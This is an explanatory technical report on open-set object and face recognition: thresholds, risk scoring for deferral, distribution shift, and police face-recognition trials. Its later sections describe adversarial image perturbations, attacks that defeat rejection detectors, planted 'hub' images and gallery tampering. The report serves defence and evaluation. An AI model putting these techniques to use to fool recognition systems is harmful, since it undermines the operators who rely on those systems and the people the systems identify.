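Steps 3 to 5 are known as RANSAC (random sample consensus). The method needs at least one draw in which all four pairs are correct. If half of the pairs are correct, a draw succeeds one time in 16, and 72 draws give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. If only a fifth are correct, reaching the same chance takes about 2,900 draws.

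The operator has to choose how close counts as a match. Kargın allowed an error of 5 pixels. *Mathematical Analysis of Image Matching Techniques* (2026) explains that a smaller tolerance makes the check stricter but discards more matches. It also defines the inlier ratio as the number of inliers divided by the number of pairs, so 24 inliers among 40 pairs give a ratio of 0.6.

Kargın compared the query with the best-matching photograph of each candidate statue. The combined score was:

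s + w · min(n, 30) / 30

Here s is the cosine similarity, n is the number of inliers, and w sets their weight. With w = 0.1, a candidate with a similarity of 0.82 and 6 inliers scores 0.84. One with a similarity of 0.80 and 27 inliers scores 0.89 and ranks above it. The cap of 30 stops hundreds of matching points from overriding the similarity altogether.

The calculation in step 3 is exact only for flat surfaces, so it suits a book cover or a printed label better than a statue, whose parts shift against each other in the image as the camera moves. Inliers can also come from the background. If someone photographs every tool on the same scratched bench, the scratches will match even when the tools differ. *Region Matters* (2026) describes a way to limit this problem in place recognition (finding where a photograph was taken). The method estimates how reliable each part of a picture is and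 gives less weight to matches in unreliable parts.

Lookalikes are harder to deal with because they share real details. An impact driver and a drill from the same manufacturer may share a battery, a logo and a handle, so they could easily produce 30 inliers. *Doppelgangers* (2023) reports that a threshold on the number of matching points can't separate pictures of the same structure from pictures of similar ones, such as two sides of a symmetrical arch. Its method therefore gives a neural network the positions of the points as well as the matches. For the two tools, this could reveal that the handles match but the noses don't. *Doppelgangers++* (2024) collects difficult examples by finding pairs of pictures that have many consistent matches but come from places far apart.

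Some evidence suggests that geometric checking is better for testing the top match than for reordering the list. *To Match or Not to Match* (Sferrazza, Berton and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering can make strong place-recognition systems worse, but that the number of inliers indicates when it would help. On the statues, however, local matching improved naming but added little to rejection. It is also slower than a similarity search. *On the Estimation of Image-matching Uncertainty in Visual Place Recognition* (Zaffar, 2024) found that the plain distance between embeddings identified wrong matches better than current methods that learn to predict uncertainty. An operator should therefore test the existing score before adding more computation.

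### Ranking decisions by their risk of error

When doubt remains, the system can defer, which means it withholds its answer and requests a person's decision or another photograph. It still uses the threshold to assign a name or "unknown" to every query. A second score ranks these decisions by their risk of error, and the operator defers the riskiest ones.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and the 100 riskiest include 30 of those errors. Deferring those 100 leaves 900 automatic decisions with 10 errors, so the automatic error rate falls from 4 to 1.1 per cent. Reviewers also have to check 70 correct decisions. Under Chow's rule, deferring a decision is worthwhile only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of a review. A later section covers whether reviewers catch the errors.

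The simplest way to rank decisions is by how close each score is to the threshold. With a threshold of 0.75, the three closest of the original workbench queries are the hairdryer at 0.71, the kettle at 0.79 and the mug in shadow at 0.68. Deferring these would catch both the confusion and the false rejection, but it would also mean reviewing the hairdryer unnecessarily. The recogniser would still accept the impact driver, at 0.88, as a drill.

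*Holistic Uncertainty Estimation For Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, 2024) lists three reasons to doubt a decision: the picture is poor, several gallery classes are similar to it, or the score is near the threshold. Its method, HolUE, accounts for all three. The encoder estimates each embedding and how precise it is, with a wider range of plausible directions for a blurred picture than for a sharp one. HolUE also calculates a probability for each gallery class and for "unknown", then measures how far these probabilities have moved from their starting values. A small network trained on labelled errors turns the measurements into a risk score.

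Erlygin and colleagues later pointed out that a large movement doesn't always mean a safe decision. Suppose a gallery has 1,000 equally likely classes, and ignore the "unknown" answer. If a query gives two classes a probability of 50 per cent each, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of movement, is 6.2. If one class gets 90 per cent and the others share the rest equally, it is 5.9. The first decision has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong and the second only 10 per cent, but the measure ranks the first as safer.

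### MPRisk

Their replacement, MPRisk, estimates the chance that the decision is wrong. It sets the prior probability that the object is unknown at 50 per cent and divides the rest equally among the gallery classes. It models each class as a cluster of directions around its prototype, and unknown objects as spread evenly over all directions. Bayes' rule then gives P_i, the probability that the query belongs to class i, and P_0, the probability that it is unknown.

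In the workbench example, each of the three classes starts with a probability of 1/6. Suppose that at similarity s, a class's cluster is 3 · e^(20(s − 0.75)) times as dense as the even spread of unknowns. Multiplying this by 1/6 gives the class's weight, and "unknown" has a weight of 1/2. Dividing each weight by the sum of all four gives the probabilities. A class and "unknown" have equal weights at a similarity of 0.75, which matches the threshold.

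MPRisk uses these probabilities to calculate four components:

- False-acceptance risk is P_0 if the system accepted the query.
- Confusion risk is the total probability of the other gallery classes if the system accepted the query.
- False-rejection risk is 1 − P_0 if the system rejected the query.
- Non-specificity is P_0 × N if the system rejected the query, where N is close to 0 for a precise embedding and close to 1 for a very imprecise one.

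The fourth component, N, is meant for spoiled pictures of known objects. Suppose someone moves a drill while the camera photographs it, and the blurred picture scores only 0.40 against the drill references. The system rejects it, and P_0 is above 0.99, so the rejection looks safe. But the high value of N shows that the picture contains too little detail to support any conclusion.

In the next table, the values of N are invented: 0.04 for the hairdryer, 0.3 for the mug and 0.8 for the blurred drill.

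| Query | Answer | False acceptance | Confusion | False rejection | Non-specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred drill | "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Kettle from above | "mug" | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Mug in deep shadow | "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Hairdryer | "unknown" | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Impact driver | "drill" | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 |
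| Drill from a new angle | "drill" | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Three of the four wrong decisions are at the top of the list, but the fourth, the impact driver, is near the bottom. The model spreads unknown objects evenly, so it assigns a very low probability to one landing close to the drills, even though other power tools cluster there.

The components can also help decide what to do with a deferred query. A new photograph may solve the problem when non-specificity is high. When the confusion risk is high, as with the kettle, showing a person the two candidates may be quicker.

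The sum in the table gives the four components equal weight. In practice, Erlygin and colleagues choose the weights on separate data with known answers. They scored each ranking by removing the riskiest decisions first and tracking the accuracy of the rest. A score of 1 means the ranking puts every error first, and 0 means it is no better than random. The table shows results for the IJB-C faces and for a collection of whales and dolphins, at two values of the FPIR before deferral.

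| Ranking score | Faces, 5% | Faces, 20% | Whales, 5% | Whales, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture quality alone | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Distance from threshold | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| HolUE | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| MPRisk, equal weights | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| MPRisk, tuned weights | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.94 |

Tuned MPRisk was clearly better at an FPIR of 20 per cent, but few operators would accept so many false matches. At 5 per cent, it was only slightly better than the distance from the threshold, which needs no new encoder or tuning. Its lead over HolUE is uncertain. In the 2024 paper, HolUE scored 0.82 on the same faces at an FPIR of 5 per cent and 0.87 at 20 per cent, well above its scores in the later comparison. The two papers used different methods to turn HolUE's measurements into a final score, which may explain the gap.

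The results show little benefit for the spoiled pictures that the fourth component targets. Removing that component changed the scores for faces and whales by no more than 0.01, although the loss was larger for speaker identification. MPRisk was also worse than the distance from the threshold at finding false rejections, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.80 for faces and 0.79 against 0.86 for whales. It was better at finding false acceptances, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.91 for faces.

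Tuning for a single overall measure can hide a serious weakness in detecting one type of error. In a test on web questions, almost all the errors were false rejections, so the tuned weights favoured detecting them. The AUROC for false acceptances dropped to 0.20, far worse than chance. An operator who is mainly concerned about wrong names should choose weights that prioritise catching them, using test data with the same FPIR as the working system.

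### Several frames of video

Taking another picture is often easier than having a person review the first. If three frames of a drill score 0.91, 0.90 and 0.52 because a hand passes in front of the third, the system can combine the scores in several ways. Using the highest score gives 0.91, but it also gives an unknown object another chance to match with each extra frame. Requiring all three frames to pass the threshold makes false acceptances rarer but rejects this drill. The plain average is 0.78. If the encoder also estimates picture quality, and each sharp frame counts five times as much as the obscured one, the average is 0.87.

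Systems can also average the embeddings before searching the gallery, or use a network that learns how much weight to give each picture. Pangelinan and colleagues note that these methods reliably improve naming in difficult conditions, but that the combined score still needs a threshold.

Extra frames reduce false acceptances less than they would if their errors were independent, because successive frames usually show the same object from nearly the same angle, in the same light, and go through the same encoder. The statue photographs that Kargın used raise a similar problem. With independent errors, a 2 per cent chance of false acceptance in each frame would give an 8 in a million chance of three in a row. But if the 2 per cent consists entirely of lookalikes that pass in every frame, requiring three frames to pass leaves the rate at 2 per cent.

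For an average of n frames in which the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent frames is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, 25 frames are worth only 1.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than 1.25. Waiting until the light changes or turning the object lowers the correlation, so that extra frames add more. For example, three views of an impact driver's handle do little to distinguish it from a drill, but a view of its nose shows a short hexagonal socket instead of a drill's chuck with jaws.

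Combining frames also changes the range of scores that known and unknown objects receive, so a threshold set on single photographs no longer gives the expected FPIR. The operator needs to recalibrate the threshold on complete clips, combining their frames the same way the system will.

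## Lookalikes, changed conditions and deliberate attacks

A threshold is reliable only for queries like those the operator used to set it. After installation, a new product may resemble a gallery class more closely than any of the stand-in unknowns did, the lighting may change, or someone may alter an image to get a particular answer. Some of the resulting failures are obvious within a day, while others can't be detected from the scores.

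### Confident mistakes about lookalikes

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, studied unknown objects that a classifier confidently mistakes for known ones. They used 100 known and 100 unknown bird species, 50 known and 50 unknown types of aircraft, and 500 known ImageNet classes, with 49,000 images from 980 similar classes as the unknowns. A frozen DINOv2 encoder produced the embeddings, and a simple classifier trained on the known classes chose the most likely name.

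Some unknown images were "confident" unknowns, to which the classifier gave a confidence of at least 90 per cent. A threshold on confidence accepted 16 per cent of all unknown birds but 44 per cent of the confident ones.

Confidence fails here because it only compares the known classes with each other. A single distance limit for the whole gallery, if loose enough for a varied class, can also accept lookalikes of a compact one.

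Plain distances were poor at rejecting unknown images. At thresholds that rejected about 5 per cent of known images, a nearest-neighbour distance accepted 60.8 per cent of unknown birds, 90.5 per cent of unknown aircraft and 42.5 per cent of the unknown ImageNet images.

A stronger encoder did not solve the problem. With the older ResNet-50, a confidence threshold accepted and correctly named 10 per cent of known aircraft, and accepted 48 per cent of confident unknowns. With DINOv2, the figures were 50 and 87 per cent. Chen and colleagues conclude that better features can amplify the risk, but this comparison is weak evidence for that, because the two systems rejected different shares of known images and each had its own set of confident unknowns. Kargın compared encoders on the statues at the same acceptance rate for known queries, and the more accurate encoders generally accepted fewer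 unknowns. The safer conclusion is that a better encoder still needs testing with lookalikes.

### Evidence from the matched class

The method that Chen and colleagues propose, EGUR-A, checks whether the query fits the particular class that the classifier has chosen. It makes four measurements:

- Support is the distance from the query to the nearest training images of that class, compared with a limit set for that class.
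- Uniqueness is how much closer the query is to that class than to any other.
- Local consistency is the share of the query's nearest neighbours that belong to that class.
- Prototype advantage is how much closer the query is to that class's mean than to the next-nearest mean.

Each measurement gives a value between 0 and 1, and the method keeps only the lowest, so a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. The local risk is 1 minus that lowest value.

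Suppose the drill photographs are very alike, so the limit for drills is a cosine distance of 0.15. The impact driver is at distance 0.12, which gives a support of 1 − 0.12/0.15 = 0.20. The real drill seen from a new angle is at 0.09, which gives 0.40. Both are far from every other class and do well on the other three measurements, so the local risk is 0.80 for the impact driver and 0.60 for the drill. A similarity threshold of 0.90 for the whole gallery would also separate these two tools, but it would reject most mugs if mugs typically score 0.80 against their references.

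EGUR-A also measures the residual, which is how far an embedding lies outside the directions in which the known images mostly vary. The total risk is a weighted average of the local risk and the residual. The weights come from known images alone, and the local risk gets 80 per cent of the weight for birds, 60 per cent for aircraft and 20 per cent for ImageNet.

The table compares EGUR-A against a confidence threshold and against ViM, an earlier score that combines the residual with the classifier's outputs. All three reject the same share of known images. Each cell gives the percentage of confident unknowns accepted, then the percentage of all unknowns accepted.

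| Images | Known images rejected | Confidence | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41.1% | 26.1 / 9.7 | 24.6 / 12.9 | 19.8 / 11.6 |
| Aircraft | 69.8% | 32.6 / 11.6 | 9.7 / 7.8 | 7.1 / 8.8 |
| ImageNet | 23.8% | 84.7 / 24.1 | 36.0 / 11.6 | 33.6 / 12.7 |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest confident unknowns on all three datasets. Its large gains over the confidence threshold are partly due to the measure, which counts only the images on which confidence is most misleading. ViM is a fairer comparison, and EGUR-A improves on it by 2 to 5 percentage points.

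In each test, one of the other two methods accepted fewer unknowns overall than EGUR-A. EGUR-A therefore helps most where the system acts on the more confident matches and a person reviews the rest, the arrangement that worries Chen and colleagues.

On aircraft, EGUR-A rejected about 70 per cent of known images and correctly named only 27 per cent. Its rule for choosing the weights includes a correction that Chen and colleagues justify with results on unknown aircraft, so the results on unknown aircraft aren't a fully independent test. On a separate set of cars, the rule chose the best of the five available weights, but the method still accepted 38 per cent of confident unknowns and rejected 32 per cent of known cars.

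The most useful finding for a gallery may be that separate limits for each class help the method reject unknowns. On aircraft, using only the four local measurements, it accepted 24 per cent of confident unknowns with separate limits and 58 per cent with shared limits. It rejected slightly more known images with separate limits (70 per cent, compared with 65). But these classes had full training sets, and an operator with five photographs per class can't estimate a limit nearly as well.

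No threshold can separate objects whose embeddings overlap, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. An operator can find the resulting false matches only by inspecting accepted matches, including those with the highest scores. Once the operator finds a lookalike, adding it to the gallery usually helps more than adjusting the threshold. If the operator does not need to identify the lookalike, the system can report any match to it as "unknown".

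### When the pictures change

A change of background, lighting or camera can make a threshold too strict or too lenient, depending on whether it makes queries less or more like the references. A simple model shows why. Suppose an embedding of length 1 has two perpendicular parts, one for the object and one for the conditions in which someone photographed it. If the object part accounts for 80 per cent of the squared length in every picture, the similarity of two pictures is:

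0.8 × (similarity of the objects) + 0.2 × (similarity of the conditions)

Suppose a real drill has an object similarity of 0.92 to the drill references, and a hairdryer has an object similarity of 0.70. The operator sets a threshold of 0.75 when conditions have a similarity of 0.5.

| Conditions, compared with the references | Drill | Hairdryer | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly similar, as in calibration | 0.84 | 0.66 | both correct |
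| Nothing in common | 0.74 | 0.56 | drill rejected |
| Identical | 0.94 | 0.76 | hairdryer accepted |

Moving the camera to a new workshop could therefore cause mass rejection, while doing all the work at the bench used for the reference photographs could cause false acceptances. If every reference shares the same conditions, the change cancels out in the margin, as it did with the plain grey background.

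If an operator adds reference pictures from a new camera for only some classes, unknown objects seen through that camera become more likely to match those classes, because the pictures share similar conditions. The operator should add pictures from the new camera for every class or for none.

Blur removes detail, so conditions may account for more of the embedding. Suppose they make up half of its squared length. A blurred drill then scores about 0.58 against a sharp drill reference with no conditions in common, and the system rejects it. But if the gallery contains a blurred drill reference, a blurred hairdryer scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85 against it, and the system accepts the hairdryer. The degraded faces described earlier showed the first of these errors. A fixed threshold that worked on clear pictures rejected almost everyone at the lowest resolution.

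Some damage also reduces the separation between known and unknown objects, so a new threshold can't repair it. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) measured this in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* while developing a defence that adds random noise to images. Their known images came from CIFAR-10 and their unknown images from six other collections.

| Noise level | AUROC | Unknowns accepted when 95% of known images are accepted |
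|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0.847 | 46% |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 82% |

The last column uses a new threshold for each noise level, so it shows the damage that remains after recalibration. Each score combines 25 noisy copies of a picture, so a single noisy photograph would probably give worse results.

Even mild changes in framing can change how a classifier labels a photograph. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) cropped ImageNet photographs to the central 90 per cent, which changed the predicted class for 5 to 14 per cent of them, depending on the network. They tested fixed classifiers, not how well a gallery-based recogniser rejects unknown objects.

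Mass rejection is easy to notice because the share of "unknown" answers jumps. Extra false acceptances are easier to miss because fewer "unknown" answers can look like an improvement. An operator also can't tell from the answers alone whether the pictures have changed or the mix of objects has. Tamang and colleagues note that researchers have not yet agreed on the best way to detect such shifts in complex data. For a fixed camera, an operator can regularly photograph a small set of enrolled objects and a few deliberately left out of the gallery. If these objects' scores change, the pictures have changed, and the operator can restore the old conditions or recalibrate.

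### Altered queries

An attacker can also make an adversarial change to a picture, slightly adjusting many pixel values in a pattern calculated to move the network's output in a chosen direction. This can make the system accept an unknown object by raising its score, or reject a known one by lowering its score. To make the system assign a particular name, the attacker tries to move the query's embedding towards that class's references.

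Rejection methods have performed badly in tests against attackers who know how the rejection score works. Gursoy and Mansard altered 2,000 known ImageNet photographs per network so that a fixed classifier would misname them, changing no pixel value by more than 4 of its 255 levels. Their detector, TriScore, was meant to flag the altered pictures by combining the overall strength of the classifier's outputs, an estimate of the smallest change that would alter the decision, and a check on whether mirrored and cropped copies get the same answer. They set its threshold to flag 5 per cent of unaltered pictures.

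The table gives the percentage of pictures that got a wrong name and also passed the detector.

| Network | Attack on the classifier only | Attack on the classifier and detector |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 86.5 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 99.3 |

On Swin-T, TriScore looked strong until it was tested on pictures made to fool it. Several simpler scores also accepted at least 99 per cent of these pictures, although the attack had not targeted those scores. Combining several scores from one network therefore gave little protection against an attacker who knew about the detector.

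The k-th-neighbour score was the method in the comparison most similar to matching against a gallery. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90 for ordinary unknown images, but only 0.55 to 0.59 for images altered to fool the classifier, even though these attacks did not target the detector.

Stoica and colleagues tested attacks in both directions and proposed a defence called ROSS. It makes 25 noisy copies of each picture, takes the median of their scores and measures how much the scores vary. The idea is that the scores of known objects should vary less. A picture whose median is below a set level keeps its median score. Above that level, a steady picture earns a bonus:

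score = L + (M − L) × (1 + 0.05 / V)

Here M is the median of the copies' scores, V is their typical distance from that median, and L is the level that 95 per cent of known images exceed. With L = 0.60 and M = 0.80, a steady picture with V = 0.02 scores 1.30, and an unsteady one with V = 0.20 scores 0.85.

The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10 after attacks that changed each pixel by up to 4 or 8 levels. PRO, a rival defence, looks for a small change that lowers a picture's score. Both defences start from the same basic score.

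| Method | Known lowered, 4 levels | Unknown raised, 4 levels | Known lowered, 8 levels | Unknown raised, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| PRO | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| ROSS | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

ROSS did about equally well in both attack directions, while PRO did much worse when the attack raised the scores of unknowns. But at 8 levels, even ROSS was not far above chance.

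Most of these attacks targeted the basic score underneath ROSS. Stoica and colleagues found that an attack aimed at ROSS itself was slightly weaker, leaving AUROC about 3 percentage points higher. They report this test for only one dataset and one attack strength, with five noisy copies. Given the TriScore results, that is too little evidence to rely on the defence against a determined attacker.

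*Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) showed that deliberately altered pictures can defeat rejection based on a network's highest output. In a small network tested with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, this score had an AUROC of 0.83 on unaltered pictures. Altering unknown pictures to raise their scores reduced the AUROC to 0.01, and altering known pictures to lower theirs reduced it to 0.06.

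They also found a case where AUROC understates the damage. When the attack raised the score of every picture, known or unknown, the AUROC stayed fairly high because both groups rose together. But the median score after the attack could be higher than 99 per cent of the original scores, so a system with a fixed threshold would have accepted most pictures.

A recogniser that can reject unknown objects may still be vulnerable to attack, though earlier researchers had hoped that rejection would provide a defence. Bendale and Boult reported that OpenMax rejected many adversarial images, but Enevoldsen and colleagues cite later studies that found it vulnerable. *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) reports that methods for helping a classifier name altered images correctly can't identify unknown objects. An operator therefore has to test rejection and resistance to attack together.

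Attacks can also target embeddings directly, without a classifier. In *Open Set Adversarial Examples*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2018) altered queries so that their embeddings pointed away from the original direction. If a drill's embedding scored 0.91 against its reference, fully reversing the embedding would change the score to −0.91. The attack reduced retrieval accuracy on collections of birds and pedestrians more than attacks designed for classifiers did. A gallery with a threshold would probably reject many such queries, which would help an attacker hide a known object.

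The strongest of these attacks use full knowledge of the network, which an attacker could realistically have when a gallery relies on a downloadable encoder. They also change a digital file, so they threaten a service that accepts uploaded pictures more directly than a camera above a workbench. To fool the camera, an attacker would usually have to change the object's appearance, and these results don't show how well that would work.

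An altered unknown object may get a normal-looking score, but a person who compares the query with the matched reference may see that they show different objects. An altered known object is harder to notice because the system returns only "unknown". Checking a sample of rejected pictures can reveal it.

### Hubs

A high-dimensional collection often contains a few items that are near neighbours of a surprisingly large number of queries. Researchers call these items hubs, and the effect hubness. For embeddings of length 1, the average similarity between a reference g and n queries q_i is:

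(1/n) Σ cos(q_i, g) = g · c

Here c is the average of the query embeddings. A reference that points in nearly the same direction as c is therefore more similar to the queries, on average, than other references are. When embeddings have many dimensions, a query's similarities to unrelated references tend to be close together, so a small advantage can make the same reference the top match for many queries.

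Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, showed that an attacker can turn almost any image into a hub by altering it slightly. They added one such image to a gallery of 5,000 photographs and searched the gallery with 25,000 written captions. The planted image ranked first for more than 21,000 of them, although they had used only 100 captions to design it. The natural hub that ranked first most often did so for 102 captions.

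Searches with photographs were more resistant. In a gallery of 200 bird species with one photograph each, the planted image ranked first for 4 to 6 per cent of queries with the two more accurate encoders, and for 13 to 20 per cent with two weaker ones. But the planted image appeared in the top ten for about 90 per cent of queries with the more accurate encoders, which matters if a person chooses from a list of candidates.

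Zhang and colleagues suggest that captions are easier to exploit because their embeddings lie far from those of images. With one encoder, photographs had an average similarity of 0.31 to their own captions, while the planted image averaged 0.39 across all captions. Two random photographs had a similarity of 0.29, so a planted image has a much smaller advantage when the queries are photographs.

These results are rankings, so they don't show how many matches would pass a threshold, but a short calculation gives a rough estimate. No reference can have an average similarity to the queries greater than the length of c. For a large number of queries, this is about √ρ, where ρ is the average similarity between two queries. With ρ = 0.29, the limit is 0.54, so a threshold of 0.75 should reject most matches to a general hub. If every query shows a power tool, ρ might be 0.7, which would raise the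 limit to 0.84 and make a specialised gallery more vulnerable to hubs.

An attacker could also alter a query so that it lies close to many gallery entries. If the query is about equally similar to several classes, its margin is small, and a rule that rejects small-margin queries should reject it.

Other hubs target one group of queries. Zhang and colleagues divided the captions into 1,000 groups by similarity and designed hubs for particular groups. These hubs ranked first for every caption in their group and for 8.6 per cent of all the original captions. The researchers then tested a defence that keeps a bank of typical queries and scales down the scores of references that rank first for any of them. The table gives the percentage of searches in which the hub ranked first.

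| Hub and queries | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| General hub, all captions | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Hub for one group, that group | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Hub for one group, all captions | 8.6 | 0.1 |

The defence stopped general hubs but barely affected targeted hubs within their group. It also made the targeted hubs harder to notice, because they almost disappeared from searches outside that group. The operator has to repeat the calculation whenever someone adds a reference, or new hubs will go undetected until the next update. A faster version still left general hubs in the top ten for 45 per cent of captions.

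Compressing, blurring or distorting pictures before the search was not a good alternative, because it reduced the rate of correct first matches by an average of 14.1 per cent. An attacker who allowed for these changes could still make the hub rank first for 24.6 per cent of captions.

An unrelated second encoder may offer more protection. Zhang and colleagues designed hubs using other encoders, without access to the target encoder. These hubs ranked first for about 76 per cent of captions on two targets but for at most 0.2 per cent on the other two. The two vulnerable encoders gave almost identical results throughout the study, so they are probably closely related. Requiring two dissimilar encoders to agree could therefore stop some attacks, but an attacker who knows both encoders can design an image that fools them both.

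### A tampered gallery

To plant a hub, an attacker must get an image into the gallery. Zhang and colleagues consider galleries of user-supplied content, such as product listings, particularly exposed. An attacker can also tamper with a gallery without altering an image, for example by filing a photograph of an unknown object under "drill". This has the same effect as an accidental labelling error, except that the attacker chooses the object.

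A planted reference can also cause rejections. Suppose someone adds a copy of a drill photograph to the gallery, labelled "kettle". A real drill that scores 0.91 as a drill may now score 0.90 as a kettle, and a rule that requires a large margin between the top two scores would reject it. The planted copy would also tighten the drill's limits in the Extreme Value Machine and in the method of Chou and colleagues.

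Tampering may show up as a sudden rise in matches to one reference, or as a class that the system starts rejecting just after an enrolment. Limiting who can enrol images and recording who added each one makes tampering easier to trace and undo. The operator can also run the test photographs after each enrolment and look for changed answers before the new reference goes into use. This can reveal a general hub or a mislabelled copy, and a targeted hub if the photographs include enough queries from its group. A person still has to confirm the new reference's label, because the test can't reveal an unfamiliar object filed under "drill" if none of the photographs resembles it.

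## When people act on the match: evidence from police face recognition

Several safeguards described so far rely on a person to catch the recogniser's mistakes. Police face recognition provides the best field evidence on whether people catch them, because officers act on the matches and often find out afterwards whether the name was right. The object tests in earlier sections end with the name the system gave and don't cover what people did with it.

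Police use two kinds of face search, which treat unknown faces differently. In live recognition, a camera films passers-by, and the software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police are looking for and alerts officers only when a similarity score reaches a threshold. In an investigative search, which British forces call retrospective facial recognition, police start with a picture of an unidentified person, often from a security camera. The software lists the most similar faces in a large collection of photographs, often without an effective threshold.

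The galleries also differ in size. London's watchlists held about 16,800 entries in January 2026, according to the Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The Police National Database, which British forces use for investigative searches, holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to the criminal justice blogger Russell Webster. An investigative search therefore compares an unknown face with about a thousand times as many records, any of which could be a lookalike.

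### Live alerts in Western Australia

Between 22 June and 31 October 2026, police in Western Australia took camera vans to 43 locations. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* reported an early update on the first three months. The Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final figures.

| | First three months | Whole trial |
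|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | 905,117 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Arrests | 79 | 122 |

The police quote false alerts as a share of faces scanned, which was about one in 153,000 over the whole trial. This is a passer-by's chance of being wrongly flagged in a scan, and it is close to the FPIR because almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist. An officer who has just received an alert needs false alerts as a share of all alerts, because that is the chance that the person ahead is the wrong one. This share was about one in 32, but with only nine errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 5.8 per cent.

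Neither figure shows how many people on the watchlist walked past the cameras undetected. To measure that, the police would have to add volunteers to the list and count how often the system recognised them.

The force treats an alert as a reason to look more closely. Officers compare the two pictures, consider the score and the conditions, and may then ask the person to confirm their identity. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest. The police commissioner said all nine wrong alerts ended in a conversation without an arrest, according to Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026).

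Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia rejected the force's error rate. He argued that the true rate will be known only when the courts have dealt with the 122 people arrested, and that it would be 50 per cent if half of them were not convicted. But a court decides whether someone committed an offence, not whether the software recognised their face, so a person correctly matched to an arrest warrant may still be acquitted. Convictions are a better measure of whether the arrests were worthwhile than of whether the matches were correct.

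### Live alerts in Britain

London has more experience with live recognition. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner reports 12 false alerts from more than three million faces in the previous year, or about one in 250,000. If the watchlists were as long then as in January 2026, that is roughly one false alert per 4 billion comparisons.

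At the first four deployments in the 2026 register, the cameras scanned about 61,000 faces with a threshold of 0.64 and produced 33 alerts. Officers confirmed 32 as correct and recorded the other as correct but unconfirmed. Only 15 alerts led to an arrest, and 14 led to no action, so a correct match often gives the police no reason to arrest anyone.

A British Transport Police trial shows that measuring false alerts only as a share of faces scanned can be misleading. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports that the force scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and received one alert, which was false. That alert represented at most 0.0002 per cent of faces scanned, a lower error rate than in Western Australia, but 100 per cent of alerts. The trial cost more than £320,000, and alerts led to no arrests.

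False alerts may also fall unevenly on different groups. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of London's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved black people. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on the proportion of passers-by who were black. If a fifth were black and everyone had the same chance of a false alert, the probability of eight or more out of ten would be less than 1 in 10,000. About half of the passers-by would have to be black for the result to be unremarkable. Even a real imbalance might come partly from who is on the watchlist, because a face is most likely to match someone of the same sex and ethnic group.

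Earlier live systems were much less reliable. Biometric Update's *Cops made poor training wheels for AI in UK face biometrics trials* describes research on two large British trials. In one, held in 2018 and 2019, the share of matches that an identity check confirmed ranged from zero to 44 per cent, depending on the day. Officers tended to agree with the software, especially when the score was high.

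The results in both countries suggest that a strict threshold and a short watchlist can keep false acceptances rare. Mistakes are also easier to correct in this setting than in an investigation, because the person is standing in front of the officer and can usually show who they are within minutes. An investigator has only a picture of someone who has left, and the person named in the search may live hundreds of miles away.

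### Investigative searches and the British threshold

British police make more than 300,000 requests for investigative searches a year, as reported in Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Searches of the national database use an algorithm from the company Cognitec, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. These searches have a match threshold, and the police have disagreed about where to set it.

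In 2024, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm. It found that searches at the threshold then in use would return more false positives for some demographic groups than for others. The police raised the threshold, which reduced both false positives and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024. Later that month, after feedback from forces, it lowered the threshold. This account comes from Biometric Update's report on an inspection by HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS).

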